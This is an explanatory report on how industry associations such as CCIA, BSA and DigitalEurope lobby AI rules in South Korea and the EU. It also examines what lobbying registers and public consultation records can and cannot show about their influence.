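# Cross-border industry coalitions and their influence on other countries' AI rules

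## How do companies try to shape AI rules outside their home country, and why?

Companies that sell AI products abroad try to influence the rules there, often through trade associations. In October 2025, for example, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), an American trade body, proposed line-by-line changes to a decree that South Korea's science ministry was drafting under the country's new AI law. Two months earlier, CCIA and five other American associations had complained about the law in a letter to the US Commerce Secretary and asked the Secretary to get South Korea to promise to delay it.

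A company's home jurisdiction is the country where it has its headquarters. A host jurisdiction is a country or bloc whose rules the company wants to shape from outside. In the Korean case, CCIA acted as a cross-border industry coalition, which is a trade association or looser alliance of companies that tries to shape a host's rules on behalf of members headquartered elsewhere.

### How governments make an AI rule

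Governments usually make AI rules in stages, and companies can intervene at any of them. Legislators pass a statute with broad duties, and a ministry or regulator then supplies the numbers and definitions in secondary rules such as decrees. Officials then publish guidance on how they read both texts, and enforcement starts, sometimes after a grace period.

Much can depend on the rules written after a statute passes. South Korea's AI Basic Act places safety duties on AI systems trained with more than a certain amount of computation, but leaves the amount to a decree. The ministry's draft decree proposed a threshold of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps of training, and left the method of counting them to further guidance. A developer who read only the statute could not tell whether it had any safety duties. IAPP, a professional body for privacy and AI-governance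 specialists, noted that the ministry would settle many of the law's other technical details in the same way.

Industry groups also lobby over when rules are enforced. CCIA asked the ministry not to enforce the new duties for at least six months and preferably a year, because it expected the final decree and some 400 pages of guidelines only weeks before the law took effect in January 2026. The ministry adopted a grace period of at least a year, according to the International Trade Administration, the US agency that promotes exports. CCIA's request may not have caused this, since the government may have had its own reasons for a gentle start. Lobbying continued after the law took effect. In August 2026 the Business Software Alliance (BSA), another American-led association, urged the ministry to hold back its notice on the safety duties until it had finished reviewing the whole act, according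 to BSA's summary of its comments.

Companies put so much work into these stages partly because nobody can object to a number before officials propose one. Officials who draft a decree also need technical information that companies hold, and far fewer outsiders are likely to read a notice on how to count training computation than to follow a parliamentary vote. A company that has lost the vote on a statute can still win a narrower definition or a later date.

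### The main associations

CCIA, founded in 1972, has its headquarters in Washington and offices in Brussels and the United Kingdom. Its members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta.

The Business Software Alliance (BSA) represents makers of business software and, by its own description (2025), works in more than 20 markets in the United States, Europe and Asia. It is based in Washington, but not all its members are American. Those named in its July 2026 letter to two US senators include Microsoft, OpenAI and IBM, as well as SAP and Siemens' software arm from Germany, Dassault Systèmes from France and Cohere from Canada. The list varies with the audience. BSA's June 2026 response to a consultation by the EU's data-protection authorities also listed Akamai and Cloudflare, two American internet-infrastructure companies that the letter to the senators did not name. Cloudflare's published list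 of memberships may explain its own absence, because it gives the company's membership as BSA "Europe and Asia Pacific". An American company can thus join an American-led association for its work abroad.

The Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), also in Washington, counts Google, OpenAI and Nvidia among its members, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). The US Chamber of Commerce represents American businesses of every kind and has counterparts in other countries, the American Chambers of Commerce or "AmChams". The Chamber's *AmChams and Partners* describes these as independent non-profits that lobby for their members and connect them with the governments of both the host country and the United States. The umbrella group AmChams in Europe includes 49 of them from 47 countries.

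DigitalEurope, in Brussels, has national associations as members as well as companies. DigitalEurope (2026) counted 43 national associations and 120 companies, while its *Who we are* page gives 134 companies. DigitalEurope stresses that all of these companies invest in Europe, "regardless of their origin". How far it speaks for the largest American firms is disputed. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels campaign group, has portrayed it as a voice of Big Tech. DigitalEurope replied that such companies are a small part of its membership, that each member has one vote and that all companies pay the same fee. Even with equal votes, some members may be able to spare more people for drafting, which may matter more than the final vote.

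The six associations that signed the letter about Korea have many members in common. *The United States*, by SOMO, a Dutch research and campaign group critical of large technology companies, lists members of several American associations. According to those lists, Amazon, Google and Meta belong to three of the six signatories: CCIA, the Software & Information Industry Association and the Coalition of Services Industries. Apple belongs to the first two, and SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* describes it as the main funder of a fourth, ACT | The App Association. ACT denies that its sponsors have any authority over its positions. Even so, an official who receives such a letter should not treat the six signatories as six separate constituencies.

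Some coalitions lack this kind of permanent lobbying staff or national base. In February 2026, fifteen companies, including Microsoft, Anthropic, Ericsson, SAP, Japan's NTT and India's Jio Platforms, formed the Trusted Tech Alliance around shared operating principles for technology infrastructure, according to the business news site Verdict.

### Five routes to a foreign rule

Direct lobbying is the most familiar route. Company staff, association staff or hired consultants meet the host country's legislators and officials, and chief executives join in on important files. According to SOMO, the heads of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all flew to Europe to meet senior policymakers while EU institutions were negotiating the AI Act. SOMO also estimates that five large American firms spent more than €35 million on EU lobbying in 2025.

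A second way for foreign companies to influence AI rules is the consultation submission, a written comment on a draft law or rule. When a government asks for views on a draft, foreign companies can usually respond on the same terms as domestic ones. Experienced associations propose new wording as well as raising objections. CCIA's comments on the Korean decree, for example, include replacement text for five articles, with deletions and additions marked, so an official who agreed could have copied it directly. Researchers can also compare the wording an association requested with the wording the government adopted.

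Companies can also ask their home government to raise a foreign rule as a trade problem. In the United States, they can do this each year through the National Trade Estimate, a report on foreign trade barriers by the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR). In September 2025, USTR (2025) invited comments on what to include, due October 30. On the deadline, CCIA announced a submission listing 516 barriers to digital trade in 61 countries, including obstacles to AI development. CCIA called such filings one of the main bases for USTR's choice of entries, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce wrote that many of the business community's views end up in the report. Both groups have an interest in appearing influential to their members, so these claims need checking against the reports.

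Industry groups also raise AI rules in filings on other subjects. In January 2026 CCIA added a section on restrictive AI regulation to its comments for the Special 301 Report, USTR's annual review of how other countries protect intellectual property. Appeals to Washington also reach the host government through press coverage. Asia Economy's *Six Organizations Including CCIA Send Letter to US Secretary of Commerce* covered the August letter for Korean readers days before their president met Donald Trump.

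The fourth route is through standards bodies, whose committees, largely staffed by industry experts, write technical specifications. Under the AI Act, a product that meets a harmonised standard (a European standard written to support a particular EU law) is presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers. Companies that help write these standards therefore help decide what compliance means in practice. BSA urges governments to develop AI standards in international organisations rather than country by country. That would spare its members duplicate work and move decisions to places where multinational companies already have people.

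Finally, a company can threaten to withhold a product or an investment. The documents contain the least evidence of this tactic. CCIA told the Korean ministry that overly restrictive rules could deter foreign investment, but that general forecast is much weaker than a named company's announcement that it will leave. Companies can make the stronger threat in private, and they can also delay a launch for technical reasons unrelated to a rule. Officials who hear such a threat have to guess whether the company would give up the sales.

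### What companies want

The most obvious motive is the cost of compliance. AI rules may require a company to test models, keep records, label outputs, publish risk policies or answer for what customers do with its product, and much of the lobbying concerns who must do these things. CCIA wanted Korea to put most duties on deployers, the businesses that build AI into a service, and fewer on the developers who make the underlying models. Two years earlier, *Market concentration implications of foundation models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) described Google and Microsoft making much the same request in Brussels. Companies defend this division by saying that deployers know how people will use the system, but it also moves costs away from the largest model makers.

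Differences between countries' rules add a second cost. If ten governments each prescribe their own format and wording for a notice that a user is talking to a machine, a company has to design, test and maintain ten notices instead of one, and users are no better informed. CCIA used this argument when it asked Korea to recognise compliance with equivalent foreign rules. The argument is a good one, and regulators often want consistent rules too. But countries can align their rules by loosening the stricter ones or tightening the laxer ones, and industry seldom proposes tightening in its submissions.

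Companies also worry that one country's rule will become everyone's. The best-known example is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the Brussels effect. In its de facto form, companies spread the rule themselves because building one product to EU requirements and selling it worldwide is cheaper than maintaining two. The strength of the effect depends on how easily a company can offer different versions in different markets. A company can easily switch off a label outside Europe, but it cannot easily train one model for Europe and another for the rest of the world.

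In the de jure form, other governments write similar rules into their own law. South Korea has partly done this. In *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, an article for IAPP, Andrews saw some influence from the EU's AI Act in the Korean law's risk classification and its treatment of human oversight, record-keeping and transparency, though stakeholders judged the Korean law less prescriptive. The American associations that wrote to the Commerce Secretary opened their complaint with the resemblance, calling the law "EU-inspired".

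Companies have more reason to lobby a government if other countries may copy its laws. A concession won in Brussels may be repeated in every law that borrows from the EU text, which can justify spending more there than European sales alone would. Once a company has met the EU's requirements, complying with a faithful copy elsewhere costs it little, but a law with similar duties and different definitions and paperwork costs it more. This helps to explain how CCIA could object to Korea's borrowing from Europe and, in the same year, ask Korea to accept compliance with foreign rules.

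### When companies favour strict rules

Not every company wants less regulation, and Vipra and Korinek explain the economic reason. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it does not grow in proportion to the size of the business. If, hypothetically, lawyers, auditors and documentation cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20% for a start-up with revenue of $50 million. A strict rule can therefore protect a large company by keeping smaller ones out, even if it costs the large company money.

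Vipra and Korinek mention the 2023 calls for regulation by the chief executives of Google and OpenAI as possible examples of incumbents seeking protection through rules. Google's Sundar Pichai had held up the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, as a template for AI, and some analysts suspect he did so because large firms had found it easier to comply with than smaller ones had. This is an interpretation of his motives, and Vipra and Korinek treat the protection of incumbents as a risk whatever the companies intend.

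The argument also works only for rules that apply to everyone. A compute threshold spares small developers and covers only the few that run the largest training runs. When CCIA objected to the Korean threshold, it conceded that the safety duties were "not onerous" in themselves, but complained that the threshold would fall mostly on American developers while missing DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that it considered comparable in capability. CCIA was more concerned about its members' position relative to their competitors than about the expense.

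Anthropic's case shows how hard it is to separate commercial motives from others. Axios reports that the company has split from OpenAI and Google over AI safety legislation and supports three US bills that would tighten export controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. Supporters of the bills want to keep that technology from China's military and AI laboratories. The bills would slow some of Anthropic's competitors, and its leaders may also find the security argument convincing. Nothing in the public record rules out either motive, and both may be at work.

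### Why companies act through associations

Companies work through associations partly because sharing the cost of policy staff in twenty capitals is cheaper than hiring their own, which few can afford. After OpenAI joined BSA, the association's chief executive, Victoria Espinel, described the company as adding "tremendous depth" to BSA's worldwide advocacy. OpenAI, a young company, in turn gained access to contacts that had taken decades to build.

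Legitimacy is at least as important a reason to work through coalitions. A ministry can dismiss one foreign company's letter as special pleading more easily than a statement on behalf of an industry. An American chamber of commerce (AmCham) is based in the host country, and DigitalEurope can point to national associations across Europe, so a request that also suits an American firm comes from a domestic body. Critics see some of this as disguise. SOMO argues that large companies fund groups that claim to speak for small businesses, creating an illusion of broad support. The groups it names reply that their funders do not set their positions. Both can be right about the same organisation, because a funder can choose groups that already agree with it without dictating their positions.

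Acting together limits what companies can ask for, because members disagree. An association usually looks for a position that none of its important members will oppose, which is often a request to delay the rule, narrow its scope or clarify its definitions. The Korean filings are full of such requests. They suit a developer of large models and a maker of accounting software equally well, and they don't commit any member to a view on how much safety regulation there should be.

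Associations sometimes take a side, and then they may lose members. Anthropic supported the three chip bills but was a paying member of ITI when the association urged Congress to drop them. It left in September 2026. ITI justified its stance by citing the "broad consensus" of its members, which is less than unanimity. An association's statement is therefore weak evidence of what any one member wants.

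### Why most known cases are American

Most of the documented cases involve American companies, surely in part because they are more active in shaping foreign rules. CCIA puts US digital services exports at $729.7 billion in 2024, $282 billion more than imports. Foreign AI rules therefore often affect American companies, which have the money to try to influence those rules and a government that responds to their concerns.

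American lobbying also looks more prominent partly because it is better documented. USTR collects complaints in a public docket every year, and American associations publish their submissions and press releases in English. A company that raises a foreign rule quietly with its own trade ministry, in a country without such a procedure, leaves no comparable record. Campaign groups that study "Big Tech" add to the imbalance because most of those companies are American. European and Asian firms belong to many of the same coalitions, including BSA and the Trusted Tech Alliance, but their part in the lobbying is harder to see.

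American companies are probably the most active in trying to shape AI rules abroad, but how far they lead is unknown, and American trade filings cannot show it. Host countries' official lobbying registers are better evidence because they cover everyone who lobbies there, whatever their nationality.

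## What do lobbying registers show, and what do they miss?

A lobbying register is an official list in which organisations declare whom they lobby for, on what, and with how much money or staff. The most important one for AI rules is the EU's Transparency Register, run jointly by the European Parliament, the Council (where national governments sit) and the European Commission (which proposes EU laws). In April 2026 it listed 17,269 organisations from 140 countries, according to *Who really has the EU's ear* (Kergueno, 2026), an analysis for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

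### What lobbyists declare in Brussels

Registration in the EU Transparency Register is voluntary, but organisations that stay out lose some access. Under the register's *Guidelines*, commissioners and their private offices meet only registered lobbyists, and anyone who wants a long-term pass to the Parliament or a speaking slot at a committee hearing must register first. In 2024 the European Court of Auditors found that such conditions covered only certain activities and only top-ranking staff. The Commission has since extended its conditions to more staff, and according to Kergueno, more than 1,400 of its officials may now meet only registered lobbyists. Members of the European Parliament (MEPs) must publish their meetings but may still see lobbyists who have not registered.

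A company that registers gives the titles of the EU proposals it is trying to influence, the associations it belongs to and the consultants it hires. It reports its lobbying staff as full-time equivalents, so three people who spend 40, 20 and 10 hours a week on lobbying count as 1.75. It also estimates its annual lobbying costs, including wages, a share of the office rent, campaigns, travel, consultants' fees and part of its membership fees in trade associations. It reports the total as a range, such as €100,000 to €199,999. The Commission adds a list of the company's meetings with commissioners, their private offices and directors-general, and of the public consultations it answered under its registration number.

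The EU register defines lobbying broadly, to include commissioned research, open letters and position papers, wherever the lobbyist produces them. But nobody has to register to answer an official's specific request for data or expertise, and companies that train large AI models probably receive many such requests. Embassies and other authorities of non-EU countries are also exempt, unless they hire a consultant or work through a body without diplomatic status. If an American company persuades the US government to complain to the Commission about the AI Act, the government does not have to declare any lobbying spending.

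### How campaign groups arrive at their totals

Most published totals come from Corporate Europe Observatory and a German campaign group, LobbyControl, which both want stricter lobbying rules. They run LobbyFacts, a database that has collected the register's contents daily since 2012. To study the digital industry, they identify the organisations that lobby on digital policy and add up their declared budgets. These budgets are declared as ranges, and according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobby power in Brussels continues to grow* (2023), the groups use the lower end of each range, except in the smallest category (under €10,000), where they use the midpoint.

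| Count | Organisations | Declared yearly spending |
|---|---|---|
| Digital industry, 2021 | 612 | €97 million |
| Digital industry, 2023 | 651 | €113 million |
| Digital industry, 2025 | 733 | €151 million |
| All sectors, 2026, only those declaring €1 million or more | 173 | €381.75 million |
| Technology organisations within the 2026 count | 23 | €73 million |

Spending by the digital industry rose by more than half in four years. Stieffatre (2025) noted in *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* that the recent arrival of OpenAI, Anthropic and the French developer Mistral in Brussels had contributed to the rise. The number of lobbyists, in full-time equivalents, rose from 699 in 2023 to 890 in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Big Tech lobby spending hits new record in Brussels, claims report*. Of the 890, 437 held a Parliament access badge, according to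 Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*.

Some of that growth comes from the number of organisations on the list, which rose by 20% between 2021 and 2025. The average amount each declared rose by 30% over the same period, from about €158,000 to €206,000. Some of the newcomers may have lobbied for years before they registered. Kergueno found that 4,112 organisations of all kinds joined the register in 2025, compared with hundreds a year for most of the previous decade, largely because the Commission and the Parliament had tightened their rules. Inflation will also account for part of the rise, since the groups add up the declared amounts without adjusting for it.

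The €151 million covers EU lobbying by 733 digital industry groups (TechCentral.ie, 2025), though newspapers often wrongly attribute all of it to "Big Tech". The ten biggest spenders account for €49 million, about a third. They include Spain's Telefónica, South Korea's Samsung and the association DigitalEurope, according to Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*. It is unknown how much of the total foreign companies spent, or how much of their spending went to lobbying on the AI Act.

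Counting only the lower end of each range understates spending. The error is proportionally largest for small organisations, because a company in the range from €100,000 to €199,999 may have spent nearly twice what the groups count. But the EU's rules also allow double counting, which inflates the total. When a company pays an association that lobbies, both may declare the same money, the company as a cost and the association as part of its budget. No one can tell from public data which error is larger.

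### Why €151 million and €73 million are both right

In June 2026 the same two groups published a ranking of the biggest spenders in every industry. LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026) covers companies and trade associations that declared €1 million or more as of 11 May 2026. It leaves out lobbying consultancies and law firms to avoid counting their clients' money twice.

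The €73 million is the total declared by the 23 technology companies and associations that each reported more than €1 million. The €151 million covers 733 organisations, most of which declared far less. The difference leaves €78 million for about 710 smaller organisations, or some €110,000 each, which is plausible for a company with one lobbyist in Brussels. This estimate is rough because the counts are seven months apart and the groups that made them may have defined the industry differently. Pisonero Hernández (2026) wrote in *Tech giants top lobbying spending* that large technology companies spent the €73 million in 2026, but the declarations cover each organisation's last reported financial year, and some of the 23 are associations.

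The league's total can be checked against its published changes. Its 173 organisations declared €27.55 million more than they had a year earlier, a rise of 7.78%, which implies that their total rose from about €354.1 million to €381.7 million. They also declared €125.28 million more than in 2020, a rise of 48.85%, which implies an increase from about €256.5 million to the same €381.7 million in 2026. The groups' arithmetic is therefore consistent, but this does not show whether the companies declared the right amounts.

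The 48.85% growth rate since 2020 needs more caution than the total, because it probably overstates the increase among large lobbyists generally. The groups selected organisations above €1 million in 2026 and then looked up their earlier declarations. A company that had cut its budget from €1.5 million to €800,000 would be left out, so a list chosen this way will nearly always show growth. The figures for single companies do not have this problem. Amazon's declaration rose from €1.75 million in 2020 to €9 million in 2026, Apple's from €2 million to €8 million, and Meta's from €4.25 million to "€10 million+", so Meta's real figure could be a good deal higher.

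It is hard to know how far to trust the declarations. LobbyControl suspects widespread under-reporting, citing, for example, a biogas association that declared twelve full-time lobbyists on a budget below €100,000. But the errors that the register's staff have corrected were mostly over-reporting. After the groups complained in 2025, the staff had nine organisations raise their figures, but additions made up only €2.45 million of the €47.7 million in total changes. Reductions accounted for €23.1 million and the removal of whole entries for €22.2 million. The groups also removed 16 of the original 189 entries from the 2026 league because they found the budgets implausibly high. These entries tended to come from little-known organisations without a Brussels office, so the figures for well-known technology companies are likely to be more reliable than average.

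### Counting meetings

Meeting records show more about access than budgets do. Marinescu's *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation* (2025) reports that large technology companies had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs in the first half of 2025. Officials also record what each meeting was about, so researchers can rank topics. MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025) reported campaign groups' finding that AI was the most lobbied topic in that period.

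*5 things to know about U.S. lobbying in Brussels* (Dalla Vecchia and Di Sario, 2026), published in the Brussels magazine *The Parliament*, gives the fullest count of meetings by nationality. It uses data that MEP Analytics, a Brussels firm, compiled from the European Parliament's transparency register, the Council's public register, a Commission database and the press services of the Parliament and Council. Between Donald Trump's inauguration on 20 January 2025 and spring 2026, American organisations held around 2,500 formal meetings with 431 MEPs, roughly 60% of the Parliament. Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft accounted for 458 of these. The American Chamber of Commerce to the EU had 101, and the US Mission to the EU, the American embassy to the bloc, had 46.

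The magazine also found that leading American technology firms raised their monthly average from 37.1 meetings at the end of the Biden administration to 44.5 under Trump. The baseline is weak because the comparison starts in July 2024, when a newly elected Parliament first sat. The earlier period is therefore only about six months long and includes a summer break, a Christmas break and the weeks when MEPs were still taking up their committee posts, so some increase was to be expected whoever was president. The count also covers every subject from trade to defence, and the article gives no rule for deciding which organisations are American.

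Meetings are also hard to match to organisations, because MEPs type in the lobbyist's name themselves and, as Kergueno points out, only slightly over half of them use the name on the register. Changes in the rules affect meeting totals even more than the list of registrants. MEPs logged 63,518 meetings from mid-2024 to April 2026, nearly as many as in the whole previous five-year term, because the Parliament had made publication compulsory for all MEPs. The American meetings are a few per cent of that number. The Commission logged 27,523 meetings between December 2024 and April 2026, more than in the five years before, for a similar reason.

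The Commission's data clearly show that its meetings are concentrated among a small share of organisations. Just 500 of more than 17,000 account for 47% of the meetings, and 84 of the 100 with the most meetings represent corporate interests. NGOs make up 27% of the register but took part in only 16% of meetings. These comparisons are safer than trends because the same rules apply to everyone at a given time.

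### Which country does a lobbyist come from?

The register can hide where a company is based, because a company may give the country of a subsidiary instead of that of its headquarters. Kergueno notes that Google therefore appears as Irish and the Chinese carmaker BYD as Dutch. Meta also registers through an Irish company, and Samsung through its Benelux business. Only six organisations on the register give China as their base, which is surely an undercount. The United States has more registrants than 21 of the EU's 27 member states, even without the American companies that register elsewhere.

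A researcher who sorts the register by country will undercount American and Asian companies and overcount Irish, Dutch and Belgian ones. Tracing each entry to its parent company by hand solves this for Google, but not for associations with mixed memberships, such as DigitalEurope or BSA. Whether such an association counts as foreign depends on which members' request it is making.

Think tanks' ties to industry are even harder to trace. Since 2021, organisations that do not represent commercial interests have declared their whole budget and their main funders instead of a lobbying budget. They must name a funder only if it gives more than €10,000 and more than 10% of the total budget. A think tank with a budget of €1 million could therefore receive €90,000 from a technology company without having to name it. The company should list the connection in its own entry if the money supports lobbying,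 but the company itself decides whether it does.

National registers also list companies' lobbying under the names of employees or subsidiaries. The Bundestag lobby register's *Sandro Gianella* (2024) shows that OpenAI first appeared in Germany's register in April 2024 under an employee's name, with spending of between €1 and €10,000. The same registration number now belongs to OpenAI Ireland Ltd. Meta is registered through Facebook Germany GmbH, a Hamburg company, which says it also represents its affiliates' interests.

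### How other countries' registers compare

Germany's register is four years old and has more than 6,200 entries, according to *Dauerbeschallung in Überzahl* (2026), a study of financial lobbying by the campaign group Finanzwende. It is more precise than the EU's, because companies declare spending in steps of €10,000, name the people who lobby and describe what they want from each law. The Bundestag lobby register's *Facebook Germany GmbH* (2026) lists 13 such aims, one of which is to pause implementation of the AI Act and lengthen the timetable for enforcement. Meta attached the papers it had sent and named the recipients. One paper went to the digital ministry on 19 May 2025, to members of parliament four days later and to the economics ministry in June. In a separate item, Meta asked for a lean German implementing law, with the federal network agency as regulator. Google's aims for the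 same law include avoiding a split of powers between the federal government and the states, according to the Bundestag lobby register's *Einsatz für innovationsfreundliche Ausgestaltung des KI-Durchführungsgesetzes* (2026).

The entries also include requests that do not fit the usual picture of industry resisting regulation. In the Bundestag lobby register's *OpenAI Ireland Ltd* (2026), the company lists two aims, a "competitive" implementation of the AI Act in Germany and the creation of a German AI safety institute. OpenAI declared spending of between €180,001 and €190,000 for 2025, six named lobbyists and a quarter of one full-time post. Meta declared about €1.45 million and 1.55 posts, or more than €900,000 a post. Most of that money must have gone on something other than those employees' salaries, so headcount alone is a poor measure of lobbying effort. Each company declares one sum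 for all its aims. Consultants file separate entries, and one, in the Bundestag lobby register (2025), names OpenAI Ireland as the client for whom it contacts members of parliament and ministry staff about AI regulation.

In the United States, companies report their lobbying spending every quarter as a single sum rather than a wide range. Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) used these reports to find that Anthropic spent $1.6 million and OpenAI $1 million in the first three months of 2026. OpenAI spent several times as much in Washington in that quarter as it declared in Germany for the whole of 2025, although the two countries may not count the same costs. American reports do not split the money by issue. Congress.wiki's *Google Client Services LLC*, a page on Google's in-house lobbyists, divides each filing's amount evenly among the issues it lists,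 which is simple but arbitrary. Any total for AI lobbying, such as the record $130 million for 2025 in Bloomberg Law's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future of AI* (2026), depends on how its compiler treated filings that list AI alongside tax or copyright.

The British register would miss most of the lobbying covered in this report. According to the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation*, the law covers only VAT-registered firms or individuals who contact a minister or a department's top official on behalf of a paying client. A technology company's own staff can meet the same minister without registering. The government publishes ministers' meetings, but Transparency International UK complains of descriptions as vague as "to discuss trade strategy". A private member's bill, the UK Parliament's *Lobbying Transparency (In-house Lobbyists) Bill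 [HL]* (2026), would extend the register to in-house lobbyists. The Prime Minister commissioned a wider review in March 2026, and Mace Magazine's *New lobbying recommendations* has since reported on proposals for reform.

Penalties also differ. According to Spotlight on Corruption's *Lobbying review*, the British registrar's highest fine is £7,500, compared with C$200,000 in Canada and $200,000 in the United States. The EU's register has no fines, and its heaviest penalty is to remove an organisation and bar it for up to two years. For a company that needs meetings with commissioners, a ban may well be worse than a £7,500 fine.

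The OECD found in 2025 that Canada met 80% of its criteria for lobbying regulation and 89% of those for practice. Japan supplied no data. South Korea met 40% of the criteria for regulation, close to the OECD average of 43%, but none of those for practice, where the average is 38%. According to the OECD's *Anti‑Corruption and Integrity Outlook 2026* (2026), Korea restricts the jobs that officials may take after leaving office, but its rules do not define lobbying or say who counts as a lobbyist, which makes it hard to require lobbyists to register. Outsiders know about American lobbying on Korea's AI Basic Act mostly from letters and comments that industry associations chose to publish.

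Within the EU, some member states have mandatory registers, others have voluntary ones, and some have none, according to the Council of the EU. Companies also lobby national governments about who should enforce the AI Act and how, as Meta's German entry shows, and in a country without a register that lobbying may leave no public trace. EU governments have been negotiating a law on lobbying on behalf of non-EU states, which the Council of the EU (2025) presents as a response to the risk of foreign interference. An American company that lobbies for itself would presumably fall outside it.

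### Access is not influence

Registers are good evidence that a company was present, that particular officials met it and, when its entries are compared over several years, that its lobbying effort grew. LobbyControl goes further and argues that the spending is getting results. Its main example for AI is the Digital Omnibus, the Commission's November 2025 proposal to amend the AI Act and the EU's data-protection rules. LobbyControl says the proposal closely matches what large technology companies and their associations had asked for.

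The spending figures are not enough to show that lobbying weakened the EU's support for its AI rules. Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had already singled out the AI Act for deregulation in a report for the Commission in September 2024, and LobbyControl itself describes the lobbyists as having a receptive audience. If politicians had turned against the rules anyway, companies would have had good reason to spend more because their requests were more likely to succeed, so budgets would have risen even if the lobbying changed nothing. Companies can also spend heavily and still lose. The industry's declared budgets grew by 16.5% between 2021 and 2023, yet in those years the EU adopted the Digital Markets Act and the Digital Services Act, two laws on large online platforms that American technology companies had fiercely opposed.

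A better test of influence starts with the text of a request. Meta's entry in the German lobbying register gives the date, the recipients and the wording of its argument for pausing the AI Act. To find out whether that argument mattered, a researcher would have to compare it with everyone else's requests and with the rule that officials finally adopted.

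## What do consultation records show about who gets what they ask for?

Many governments publish the written submissions they receive on a draft rule, so researchers can compare what different groups asked for and check the final rule to see who got it. For AI rules, researchers have mostly compared the requests and seldom checked the outcome. Most of the main datasets also leave out where a company is based, and the one study that compares senders by headquarters relies on the location they reported.

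### How researchers build a consultation dataset

Researchers first have to collect the submissions, which governments often scatter over many websites. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gathered 42.3 million comments on American federal rules from 16 government systems, covering 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026. Only about 71% were usable, because some records were unreachable and some files unreadable. The total is also a poor guide to how many people had something distinct to contribute. The Federal Communications Commission accounts for 30.6 million of the comments, and its 2017 proceeding on internet regulation alone drew about 25 million, many of them copies of a campaign's template. Researchers therefore group near-identical comments and count each group once.

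Some governments do not publish submissions, and others withhold some of them or leave out the senders' names, so outsiders cannot always compare a company's request with the result. *Lost in Translation* (Aaronson and Moreno, 2025) compares AI consultations in Australia, Colombia and the United States partly because those governments publish submissions, whereas Canada withholds them for privacy reasons. Even in Australia, 63 of the 510 submissions to a 2023 consultation on AI stayed confidential. In California, the expert working group that wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) summarised the more than 60 responses to its draft without naming the senders.

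Researchers must also work out who sent each submission. The US government removes organisations' names from its bulk downloads of comments to the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), so Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, inferred the type of sender from the comments' titles. They classified 28.6% of the comments as coming from organisations under a loose rule and 14.4% under a strict one. Such choices can determine whether industry appears to dominate a consultation. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, instead researched each organisation and recorded subsidiaries under their parent company, so comments from Google and its subsidiary DeepMind count as coming from one organisation.

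Researchers then code what each sender wanted. Some consultations include a questionnaire, which supplies numbers. Free text has to be interpreted, and researchers increasingly use language models for this. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, tested this method on 348 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on AI that contained both free text and questionnaire answers. A model scored the text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, rights and explainability. Five runs gave almost identical scores, but these barely matched the same senders' questionnaire answers. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability.

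The mismatch was largest for business associations, which expressed much more concern in their text than in the questionnaire. Public authorities expressed less concern in their text. The mismatch arises partly because the prompt was about whether a text discussed safety risks, while the questionnaire measured how concerned the sender was. Associations also write for regulators, customers and investors at once, and Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not claim to know which of these causes matters most. They used one model and one prompt, so a different model or prompt might do better.

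An association can devote pages to the risks of AI in order to argue that existing law already deals with them. Studies of influence therefore need to code what a submission demands, such as a higher threshold or a later date, rather than how much worry it expresses. It also helps if readers can check the coding. In *Traceable by Design*, Bertaglia, Gui and colleagues (2026) attached word-for-word quotations to the topics that a model found in 4,322 submissions on the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act, which covers online consumer protection.

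Finally, researchers compare the requests with the draft and the final text. They usually split both versions into separate obligations, match each comment to the obligation it addresses, and record whether the government kept, reworded, changed or dropped that obligation. Software has difficulty distinguishing reworded obligations from changed ones. When Fan and Yao checked their text-similarity method by hand, it failed on this distinction. For instance, changing a compute threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP alters one character but makes the threshold ten times higher.

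### What businesses wanted from the EU's AI rules

The best-known study of what different groups wanted from the AI Act is now mostly of historical interest. *AI Regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2023) uses the consultation that the Commission held from February to June 2020, the year before it proposed the law. Of the 1,216 responses, the study excludes 460 that did not identify the sender, 132 from private citizens and 119 from organisations outside the EU. Companies and business associations sent 201 of the remaining 505.

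Respondents rated six possible harms of AI, such as discrimination, and six possible legal requirements, such as human oversight and record-keeping, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). Tallberg and colleagues averaged each set of ratings and estimated a typical score for each type of respondent.

| Type of sender | Concern about AI | Support for strict requirements |
|---|---|---|
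| Business | 3.92 | 4.18 |
| Academic institutions | 4.39 | 4.54 |
| NGOs | 4.60 | 4.72 |
| Others, including trade unions and public authorities | 4.57 | 4.76 |

Businesses were less worried than everyone else and wanted laxer rules, but still rated the requirements as important. Technology companies seemed less worried than other businesses, though the evidence was weak, and wanted rules about as strict as other businesses did. The gap between businesses and everyone else was wider in countries with a stronger commercial AI sector.

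These scores are too general to predict what companies would later lobby for. A company can rate human oversight as very important and still object to every definition of it that legislators propose. The free-text answers showed more of the disagreement. CCIA's European arm warned that strict liability for AI would have a "chilling effect on innovation", and DigitalEurope wanted to spare companies that serve global markets from burdensome requirements. Respondents wrote before ChatGPT existed, so the data contain little about the rules on general-purpose models that later caused much of the dispute.

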